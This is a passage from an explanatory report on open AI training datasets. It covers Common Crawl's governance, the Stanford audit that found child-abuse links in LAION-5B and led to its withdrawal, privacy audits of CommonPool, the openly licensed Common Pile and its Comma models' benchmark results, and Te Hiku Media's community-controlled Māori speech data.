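Common Crawl does well on few of Ostrom's eight principles. Its boundaries are open, since any site that doesn't object may be included and anyone may use the archive. The heaviest users owe nothing in return, although some donate. A small board and its staff set the rules, and the millions of people who wrote the pages have no vote. A writer who objects to the rules can send an email, hire a lawyer or block the crawler.

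Disputes are slow and expensive to settle, as the publishers who waited more than two years found. There are almost no sanctions, and Skrenta has said that he doesn't want to police the archive's users. The filtered datasets that others build from the archive look a little like the nested layers in Ostrom's scheme, but a publisher who asks Common Crawl to remove an article would also have to ask the makers of C4, FineWeb and dozens of other datasets.

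Monitoring is the exception. It works because Common Crawl's files are public, an advantage Ostrom's villages didn't have. Reisner, a journalist, used the files' timestamps to show that a promise of deletion had not been kept. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the same check on those companies' private crawls. But Ostrom's monitors answered to the users of the resource and could start the process of imposing a penalty, while Reisner could only publish what he found. A year later, Common Crawl was still leaving it to each user of the archive to decide whether a publisher's refusal counts.

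## LAION-5B: an open image dataset that outsiders could audit

LAION-5B was a public list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) built it from Common Crawl and released it in 2022 so that people outside the big technology companies could study how image models learn. In December 2023 an audit found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and LAION withdrew the dataset. Critics of open data can cite the case because anyone could download the links, but the auditors also depended on that access.

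### Links, captions and a match score

Web pages often attach a short description to an image for readers who can't see it. LAION collected these descriptions and the images' addresses, then used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to test whether each description fitted its picture. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and the match score is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). LAION kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored above 0.26. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that it contains 2.32 billion English pairs and that its makers used the data to replicate models such as CLIP.

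The score measures only how well the caption matches the image, so a scan of somebody's passport captioned "passport" would pass. LAION ran its own filters for illegal content but mostly labelled pornography instead of removing it.

LAION distributed a table of links rather than images, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to run a program that downloaded each image from its address. Stability AI helped pay for the dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, and parts of it were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Midjourney and Google's Imagen were also trained on LAION data. Fortune (2023) reported that Google kept Imagen private in 2022 after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. OpenAI said it did not use LAION. In its release post, LAION had advised against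 building finished products from the dataset, but it could not enforce this advice.

### Checking images that researchers may not look at

People suspected the problem long before anyone measured it. 404 Media found messages on LAION's public chat server showing that its leaders knew in 2021 that abuse images might get into their datasets. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harms, said the evidence had all been anecdotal. This was partly because the law bars private researchers from looking for abuse images and, Thiel said, would have required anyone who came across one to report it.

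Thiel's team began work in September 2023, after an outside party brought it a sample of suspicious links. That party had already tried and failed to get anyone to act. The team relied on *hashes*, short codes computed from an image file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when an image is resized or recompressed, so it also finds near-copies. Child-protection bodies keep databases of hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can check a file for a match without viewing the file or the known images.

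The researchers sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which fetched the images itself and reported whether they matched. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff could lawfully view the images and remove false matches. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) gave the researchers access to cryptographic hashes for a further check. A classifier from the nonprofit Thorn flagged possible abuse images that were not yet in any database, and C3P reviewed these too. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers viewed no abuse content and sent the addresses to NCMEC and C3P so that the images could be taken down.

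*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in LAION-5B, of which outside parties had validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had examined more than 32 million entries and called its count a significant undercount. About 30 per cent of the links the team checked were already dead, so a model trained in 2022 may have learned from images that had since disappeared. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true figure was two to five times what he had found.

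### Withdrawal and a cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, when Stanford had known for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw normally tell the owner first and allow time for a fix. The complaint was fair, since an earlier warning would have stopped new downloads sooner. But the findings themselves were probably not a surprise, given what LAION's leaders had discussed in 2021.

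Publishing a corrected dataset risked creating a guide to abuse images, because anyone could compare the old and new versions and list the missing links. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first assumed the team could simply find the links and remove them, but that this problem changed his mind. LAION therefore deleted tens of millions of other links at the same time, mostly to pornography or other doubtful material, to hide the illegal ones among them. People who hold old copies can remove everything that is absent from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

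LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, on 30 August 2024. LAION removed 2,236 links that matched hashes from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images) or Stanford. It also removed links to pictures, reported by Human Rights Watch, that exposed children's private details. The new version is free, but users must state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

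LAION could clean up the dataset without opening any links because it already had hashes of the images. It had computed them in early 2023 as checksums, after researchers showed that an attacker could poison the dataset by changing the image behind a link.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. But it is an upper bound only on the images that those lists could identify. LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies, and the lists don't include images that nobody has reported. LAION's claim that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead is better supported, since child-protection bodies work to get known images taken down.

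### A shared list that few may hold

A hash database is a kind of data commons with tightly restricted access. Public-interest bodies maintain it, and platforms, researchers and dataset makers benefit from it without seeing the images. These bodies have good reason to restrict access, because an offender with the full list could check which images the police already know about. LAION would like wider access and has proposed mixing the hashes with many irrelevant ones so that more dataset makers could use them safely.

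Thiel believes LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-protection body. LAION's later figures suggest that the choice of body would have mattered. The IWF's 2.2 million hashes matched only 18 of the 2,236 links identified in total, so a developer who worked only with the IWF and used exact matching would have missed almost all of them. C3P's 14 million hashes matched 1,129 links, and 3,114 hashes from Stanford's own investigation of the dataset matched 1,714. These figures add up to more than 2,236 because the lists overlap.

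Images can also be online before anyone adds them to the lists. Many of the links in LAION-5B led to large platforms such as Reddit and WordPress, which check images when users upload them. Thiel thinks much of this material was uploaded before the platforms began checking, or before the images were in a database.

Models are harder to test than datasets, because testing whether a model can produce abuse images risks creating one. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies in Britain were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows the government to authorise particular testers and give them a defence against prosecution. Ministers may attach conditions,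 charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

Nobody can rely on this defence until ministers make the regulations it requires. It is also written for tests of what a technology can create, and does not clearly cover a researcher searching a dataset for images already in it. Stanford's arrangement, in which the researchers handled addresses and hashes and an authorised body handled the pictures, is still the better model for that work.

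### Later audits of open image sets

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) has since audited another open dataset itself: NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software that detects nudity, often for content moderation. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The dataset had been available on the site Academic Torrents since June 2019, and C3P found over 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Anyone could have downloaded NudeNet in those years, but that didn't mean somebody with the authority and tools to check it had done so.

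Researchers who audit a dataset for personal information can usually open the images themselves. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) studied DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs, also from Common Crawl. In April 2025 they took a random sample of 0.1 per cent of the links, or 12.8 million, and found that about a fifth no longer worked. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal details, then checked flagged images by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

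To estimate how many résumés the dataset contains, the researchers ran a keyword search on the sample, which produced 3,634 images that they could download. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé that didn't look fake. For 168 of those, they found an online profile or news article that matched at least three details, such as a job title or university. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so they estimated about 168,000 such résumés in the whole. The standard error of a count of rare items is roughly its square root, here 13. The researchers used a margin of about two and a half standard errors, wider than usual because they were making several estimates at once, which gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000 for the whole dataset. They report the lower end, "at least 136,000".

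They also tested the automatic face blurring that CommonPool's makers had added to protect privacy. They ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face but the makers' tool had found none. They checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 109 million images with faces that the tool had missed (the low end of their range is 100 million). Most of these faces were very small, which makes the people harder to recognise, but some were clear portraits.

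Both figures are probably too low, because the text searches were in English and Amazon's detector misses some faces. But they are better estimates for a whole dataset than Stanford's count of 1,008, because Hong and colleagues chose their images at random. Stanford looked first where abuse images seemed most likely, so its count can't be extrapolated to the other 5.8 billion links.

### What withdrawal cannot reach

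After LAION deleted its table, the images remained on the web and copies remained on other people's disks. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. He also told Hendrix that nobody was quite sure how the law applied to a research group with a thousand illegal images among billions, because lawmakers had more deliberate collectors in mind.

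Responsibility for removing personal data is also divided. Hong and colleagues report that when a person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION author answered that the website hosting the images was responsible. But if the website deletes the images, copies that people have already downloaded remain. CommonPool works in the same way, and by late 2024 people had downloaded it and its related datasets 2.2 million times. CommonPool's makers meant it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use.

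Trained models are even harder to correct, because deleting the images after training does not change a model's parameters. Thiel thinks that most of the harm comes from models, especially Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from which users have made thousands of variants, many for producing explicit images. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make sexual images of real schoolchildren. His report recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In 2024 the company Runway removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but this did not affect copies that people already had.

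Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers some of those copies. Under the Act, making, possessing or supplying a model made or adapted to create child abuse images is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, although this provision was not in force when the Act passed. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose, not developers whose general models others misuse.

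Removing every illegal image from the training data might not have stopped models from producing abuse images. Stanford's report says that the abuse images in the data probably had some influence on the models' output, but may not have added much to the models' ability to combine two subjects they had learned separately, children and sexual activity. Hash matching cannot address this, because the models may have learned each subject from legal images. Thiel therefore suggests that dataset makers consider leaving out explicit material, or pictures of children, altogether.

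### Would a closed dataset have been safer?

LAION's openness spread illegal material. Thiel has said that a scrape of the entire internet should have stayed within a research operation, if anywhere, and that nobody should have released it without much more rigorous checks. But he also told Hendrix that his audit was possible only because the makers had been open about their training data. These views are compatible, because Stanford needed to test links of its choice, and a release limited to vetted researchers would have allowed that. Public release had the added advantage that Stanford didn't need LAION's permission, which a gatekeeper worried about its reputation might have refused.

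With a closed dataset, outsiders know only what the owner tells them. In 2025 NCMEC received more than a million reports of suspected AI-related CSAM, up from 67,000 in 2024. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it gathered for training. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, says that Amazon removed the material before training but gave almost no information about where it came from. NCMEC could not act on the reports. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says that it warned NCMEC of this in 2024 and that it lacked the details because third parties had supplied the data.

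Amazon's numbers do not show that its data was worse than LAION's, because Amazon deliberately set its scanner to flag too much and says that a high percentage of the matches were false. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected material, Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data, and Meta wouldn't say whether it had found any. NCMEC received only a handful of reports from companies other than Amazon. Those companies may have had cleaner data or searched less thoroughly, and outsiders cannot repeat the scans to find out. The European Union now requires public summaries of training data, but outsiders cannot use a summary to run a hash check.

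The other companies' few reports included details that NCMEC could pass to the police, so a closed dataset can support investigations if its owner records where each file came from. LAION-5B had this information because every entry was a web address. But publishing those addresses exposed LAION to an audit that its closed competitors never faced, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved to some degree, but their makers had become less open about how they trained them.

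## The Common Pile: training only on openly licensed text

The Common Pile is a collection of mostly English text that the research group EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025. It is meant to contain only works in the public domain and works whose owners already allow anyone to reuse them, whereas Common Crawl and LAION gathered material first and dealt with objections later. It contains about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes how the collection was built and tests whether a model trained on it can compete with models trained on unlicensed text.

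EleutherAI's earlier dataset, the Pile, became a standard resource for researchers, but it included a collection of pirated books called Books3. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) recounts that it went offline under pressure from rights holders. EleutherAI's blog post on the new release, *The Common Pile v0.1*, argues that lawsuits have hardly changed how companies collect training data but have made them disclose much less about it. An openly licensed dataset is easier to keep online, where outsiders can continue to check it.

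### What counts as open

Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation. A work qualifies if its owner lets anyone access, use, change and share it for any purpose. The Creative Commons licence CC BY, which requires only credit, meets this standard. So does CC BY-SA, which also requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations do not meet it.

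No widely used open licence mentions AI. EleutherAI relies on clauses that permit use in media and formats not yet invented, though Kandpal and colleagues concede that a writer who chose such a licence may never have thought about language models.

Computer code makes up 4.8 of the 7.6 terabytes that the project counts in detail. Government and legal documents add 1.2 terabytes, most of it American patents. The rest includes wikis, research papers, web pages, old books, discussion forums, textbooks and video transcripts.

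### Licence laundering

A licence is only valid if the person who granted it had the right to do so. *Licence laundering* means reposting somebody else's work under a licence the poster had no right to grant, as when a fan uploads a film clip to YouTube and marks it CC BY. Software that relies on the label would accept the clip.

Kandpal and colleagues therefore used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, because its licence information is known to be unreliable. They also rejected YouTube Commons, an existing set of video transcripts, and instead hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original work and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. They removed wikis that seemed to consist largely of song lyrics or transcripts.

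Web pages needed the most checking. The team searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with a Creative Commons marker, but a marker may cover just one photograph on a page. People then inspected the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where the licence clearly covered all of it. Automatic detection alone would have included the other 463.

An open licence on a web dataset can also mislead, because it applies to the compilation and gives nobody rights to the individual pages. It is also unsettled whether anyone can openly license text generated by a model trained on unlicensed work, so the team avoided such text.

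The Common Pile takes its question-and-answer datasets from the hand-checked records of the Data Provenance Initiative, the volunteer group that audited website opt-outs. For the initiative's *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, they found licence omission rates of more than 70 per cent and error rates of more than 50 per cent.

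Such errors still spread. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, describes a dataset called Tamil Alpaca whose page gives a licence that allows commercial use, although the Stanford data it derives from is for non-commercial use only. The model's developers noticed the conflict but released their model for commercial use, reasoning that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data. They acknowledge that this is not settled law.

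The Common Pile comes with no guarantee that all its text is openly licensed. Owners can change their licences, and a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book. The Hugging Face model card for *Comma v0.1-2T*, the project's own model, warns that some of the training text may not have been openly licensed.

### From eight terabytes to a training set

The team then filtered the raw collection into a training set, shrinking it from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. They removed non-English text, badly scanned pages and toxic language, and replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. They treated two documents as duplicates if more than 90 per cent of their 20-word sequences matched. For code, they kept 15 programming languages and favoured well-documented, educational files, which reduced the code from 4,775 gigabytes to 260.

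The team also decided how many times a model should read each source, because the largest sources were not the most useful. They trained a small model on each large source, tested it, and assigned more readings to the better sources, up to six. If source *i* has size *sᵢ* and the model reads it *rᵢ* times, its share of the training text is *rᵢsᵢ* / Σ*rⱼsⱼ*. The main set of research papers is 183 gigabytes, and six readings make it 27 per cent of the training text. Patents take up 661 gigabytes, but the model reads only a quarter of them, so their share is 4 per cent.

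### How good are the models?

In the first experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, changing only the dataset. Like the Common Pile, Common Corpus, the Open License Corpus and KL3M are intended to be openly licensed. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents. The Pile and FineWeb are not openly licensed. ARC and MMLU test knowledge of science and other school or university subjects, and the other three tests in the table cover everyday common sense.

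| Training data | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, filtered | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 | 65.8 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 26.4 | 61.0 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 59.4 |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 26.8 | 58.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 31.5 | 66.8 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 73.4 |

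The model trained on the Common Pile outscored those trained on other openly licensed sets on every test, including two not shown here, and outscored the one trained on the Pile on five of seven. It did clearly worse than the FineWeb model on common sense. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an everyday scene continues, which depends heavily on having read about hobbies, sport and personal life, and these subjects are rare in openly licensed text. The Common Pile model's 0.4-point lead over the FineWeb model on MMLU means little, because both scored barely above the 25 expected from random guessing.

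In a second, larger experiment, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. They compared these with models from 2023 and early 2024 that had the same size and training length but were trained on unlicensed text. HumanEval measures how many programming problems a model solves in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval |
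|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 52.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 44.5 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 50.8 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 49.5 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 57.2 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 |

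Comma is strong at programming and weak at common sense, as the first experiment would suggest. The paper reports that the smaller-budget Comma beat the models it was compared with on over half of the 11 tests. That is true for the three models in the main chart, but the appendix adds two more, and one of them, StableLM, does better on MMLU. When all five are included, Comma leads on five of the 11 tests.

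The two-trillion-token model led on four benchmarks. Its training made about two passes through the same mixture, and up to 16 passes through some sources. It scored seven points lower on ARC-Challenge than the one-trillion-token model. Kandpal and colleagues expect a mixture designed for the longer run to do better.

The table includes Alibaba's Qwen3 8B as a reference point because it was trained on 18 times as much text as the larger Comma run. Qwen3 scores 27 points higher than Comma on MMLU and 50 points higher on HumanEval, although Open Future lists it among the models that Comma equals or beats. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, with equal budgets, openly licensed text could produce a model about as good as those of 2023.

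### Larger, older and better-documented collections

Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, covers many more languages than the Common Pile. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports just under two trillion tokens, with at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. A later update brought the total to 2.267 trillion and added material from Asia, Africa and Brazil, according to Walled Culture's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (2026). A Pleias model with 1.2 billion parameters almost matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a multilingual grammar test (0.797 against 0.799) but did worse at choosing the right ending for a story (0.526 against 0.594).

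The two teams disagree about how well Common Corpus records its licences. Langlais and colleagues write that every item has a licence, though elsewhere in their paper they claim this only for the "vast majority". Kandpal and colleagues say that some of its sources lack full licence information for each document. Common Corpus also uses OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected for the Common Pile. Common Corpus is larger, but it therefore has a greater risk of laundered licences. Nobody has measured how many either collection contains.

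Libraries can often supply better records. The Institutional Data Initiative's *institutional-books-1.0* contains 983,004 volumes (242 billion tokens) from Harvard's library and lists each volume's rights status from the HathiTrust database. The books are in the public domain, at least in the United States, but the initiative requires users to give contact details and agree not to redistribute the files or use them commercially. Open Future sees this collection as a commons and the Common Pile as open data, because the restrictions let Harvard learn who uses the books and negotiate with large companies. The restrictions also keep companies from freely building products on books that copyright no longer protects.

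Smaller collections from 2026 fill particular gaps. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) offers 36 billion tokens of Dutch text found in no other pretraining dataset. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes 294,369 Polish documents from before 1918 and publishes the legal basis for using each one. In August, Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer launched OpenWALDO, a project to build a shared corpus with a "bill of materials" linking sources and licences to the models trained on them, according to GlobeNewswire's *Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer builds OpenWALDO* (2026).

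Other developers document their data fully but don't restrict themselves to open licences. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that outsiders can rebuild about 99 per cent of the training mixture for the model Soofi S, but much of that mixture is web text that is merely available to download. The American institute Ai2 released *Olmo 3* with its training data in November 2025. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM did the same in September 2026 for six models called K2 Horizon, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

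The strongest models still come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish neither the models nor their training data. In *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, a Reuters story published by CNA, IFM's founder, Eric Xing, presents K2 Horizon as proof that a model can be both open and competitive. Confirming that would require independent tests against the leading closed models. Models trained only on openly licensed text are much further behind. Comma performs far below Qwen3 8B, which was already a small model when it came out in April 2025.

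### What researchers can do with a documented corpus

A researcher who has a model's full training text can search it for the source of something the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's tool for doing this. The tool uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps.

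*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the tool splits the model's answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest passage that appears word for word in the corpus. The tool trims matches that break off in the middle of a word and drops any contained in a longer match. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it found exact matches for phrases about her birthplace and her 1988 Eurovision win.

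A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from a document, but not that it did. The same sentence about Dion may appear on thousands of pages, and the model may have combined facts from many others. The tool can also miss sources that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source first, because each new name interrupted the match.

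Researchers also can't fully trace training text that a closed model wrote. The blog post *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used output from Qwen and GPT-4 in Olmo's later training. A researcher can find those passages in Olmo's data but can't trace them back to the data Qwen and GPT-4 were trained on.

Researchers can measure *memorisation* by giving a model the opening of a training document and counting how often the model continues it word for word. This matters for privacy as well as copyright, since a model may repeat somebody's phone number. The Common Pile's published mixture would let researchers test the effect of repetition, because the one-trillion-token Comma model was trained on arXiv papers about six times and Project Gutenberg books about once. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) trains a small model, TinyComma, on the Common Pile as part of a method to stop other models from reproducing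 copyrighted text.

Checking for test questions in the training data is even simpler. Kandpal and colleagues dropped a common-sense test called Winogrande from their first experiment because they knew it was in the Common Pile.

Kandpal and colleagues worried that the Data Provenance Initiative's question-and-answer datasets, about half a per cent of the mixture, gave their 1.7-billion-parameter model an unfair advantage on tests, so they retrained it without them. Its score fell from 39.9 to 37.6 on HellaSwag, from 65.8 to 63.8 on PIQA and from 29.5 to 28.7 on MMLU, but rose from 29.6 to 30.8 on CommonsenseQA. The retrained model still beat all three openly licensed rivals on every test, so those datasets do not explain its lead. Changes of a point or two may be due to chance, since the team reports only one run with the datasets and one without.

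Safety researchers could use the same method to find out whether a model learns a dangerous skill or a habit of deception from a particular kind of text. The method's cost limits them to small models, which may not behave like large ones. Ai2's newest release, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), suits this work. It includes five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with copies saved during training so researchers can see when a model learned something.

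EleutherAI also wants training data documented so that companies can be held accountable. Some companies warn that their models could help people write malware or design weapons, and EleutherAI argues that auditors should be able to check whether those companies filtered such material out of the training data. Auditors could do this through controlled queries, even if the data were not openly licensed.

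### Too little text, and the wrong kind

The Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens after filtering for the Comma models, judging by the sizes that Kandpal and colleagues report. Qwen3 was trained on nearly 80 times as many tokens. EleutherAI attributes the gap with FineWeb to this shortage, because developers who start with more text can discard more of it. The supply is growing, and roughly half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that even their two trillion tokens are enough only for small models.

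Critics also expect openly licensed text to be old and official, since copyright expires with age and American federal documents never had it. This is true of the raw material but much less true of Comma's training mixture. After reweighting, patents, court decisions and other government text make up about 9 per cent of the mixture, old books about 2 per cent, and research papers 34 per cent. The mixture is heavily academic and technical, which fits Comma's test scores. Common Corpus has more historical material, and Pleias built a classifier to find the racist and otherwise harmful language in it.

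An open licence doesn't remove every legal risk. Weinberg (2025) notes in *do open datasets matter* that if American courts decide that training is fair use, developers won't need a licence at all. If they decide otherwise, developers must obey the licence, and most open licences require credit to the author. A dataset can list its authors, but nobody knows how a model should credit the sources of two trillion tokens in its answers. Mahari and Longpre explain in *Discit ergo est* that infringement can occur when text is copied, when a model is trained on it and when the model generates output. Permission to copy the text does not automatically cover training or output.

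A licence is also no evidence that a text is true or harmless. Harvard's initiative warns that its books contain racism, colonial attitudes and inaccurate information. A nineteenth-century medical manual, for example, is free to use but may give dangerous advice. Anyone who wants to poison a model can put an open licence on the planted text, although the Common Pile's manual review of large websites and video channels makes some ways of planting such text harder.

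Filtering also misses some personal details. Pleias found that a standard tool on its basic settings caught phone numbers in only 55 to 60 per cent of the texts that contained them, and that custom rules raised this to 85 per cent.

The Common Pile's filters screened for toxic language and contact details, but not for hazardous knowledge. About a quarter of the 6.3 million papers in its main academic source concern biology, and checking their licences does not show whether any could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

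## Te Hiku Media: Māori control of Māori language data

The Common Pile draws on works whose owners already let anyone reuse them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, instead keeps control of its recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and decides who may use them or the speech tools it has made from them. Te Hiku is a charity that belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, and has broadcast from the town of Kaitaia since 1990.

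The suppression of te reo, the Māori language, helps explain Te Hiku Media's caution about outsiders. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and schools shamed or beat pupils who spoke te reo. Within a generation, the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90 to 12 per cent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Te reo became an official language in 1987, and three years later the government began to fund tribal radio stations.

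### From a radio archive to a speech model

Te Hiku's archive holds thousands of hours of audio, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking te reo. Most members of the five iwi live outside the Far North, so Te Hiku wanted to put the archive online. It launched its own website in 2014 because it didn't want to give the recordings to YouTube or Facebook. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's history of the project, explains that anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works, a right that could cover training a model and selling access to it.

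Learners needed transcripts to follow the recordings, but few people knew te reo well enough to write them. Speech recognition software could do the work, but training it required audio with matching text, which Te Hiku didn't have. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, and his colleagues Keoni Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan collected this data by asking people to read sentences aloud, which many learners could do even if they couldn't transcribe an elder's speech. Te Hiku prepared sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. It approached dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, among other groups, and one teacher recorded 4,000 phrases.

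In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours of speech. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020), Te Hiku's own summary, also reports more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train DeepSpeech, an open-source system from Mozilla. The Pulitzer Center reports that the first model was 86 per cent accurate.

Engineers usually measure such models by *word error rate*, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of words in a correct transcript and *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the model substitutes, drops and inserts. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), Te Hiku's team reports that the rate on its own benchmark fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the team adopted a newer model design and expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.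 An accuracy of 86 per cent would normally mean an error rate of 14 per cent, so the two figures probably come from different tests or versions of the model.

NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports 92 per cent accuracy for te reo and 82 per cent for speech that mixes te reo with English. NVIDIA makes the chips and software that Te Hiku used. At 82 per cent, a transcript has roughly one error in every six words, which is a serious limitation in a country where most Māori speakers also use English.

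### A better score and a worse model

Te Hiku considers more than a model's error rate when deciding whether to release it. Three or four engineers study the figures, two or three language specialists read the transcripts, and they all meet to decide. Leoni and colleagues describe a case in which the specialists' judgment outweighed the error rate.

The existing model tended to drop text when the speaker changed, so the engineers joined clips of different people and trained a new version on them. The error rate improved, but the specialists noticed that the new model no longer handled a feature of the Far North dialect correctly. Many native speakers there pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), though everyone spells it with *wh*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", two words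 that make no sense together.

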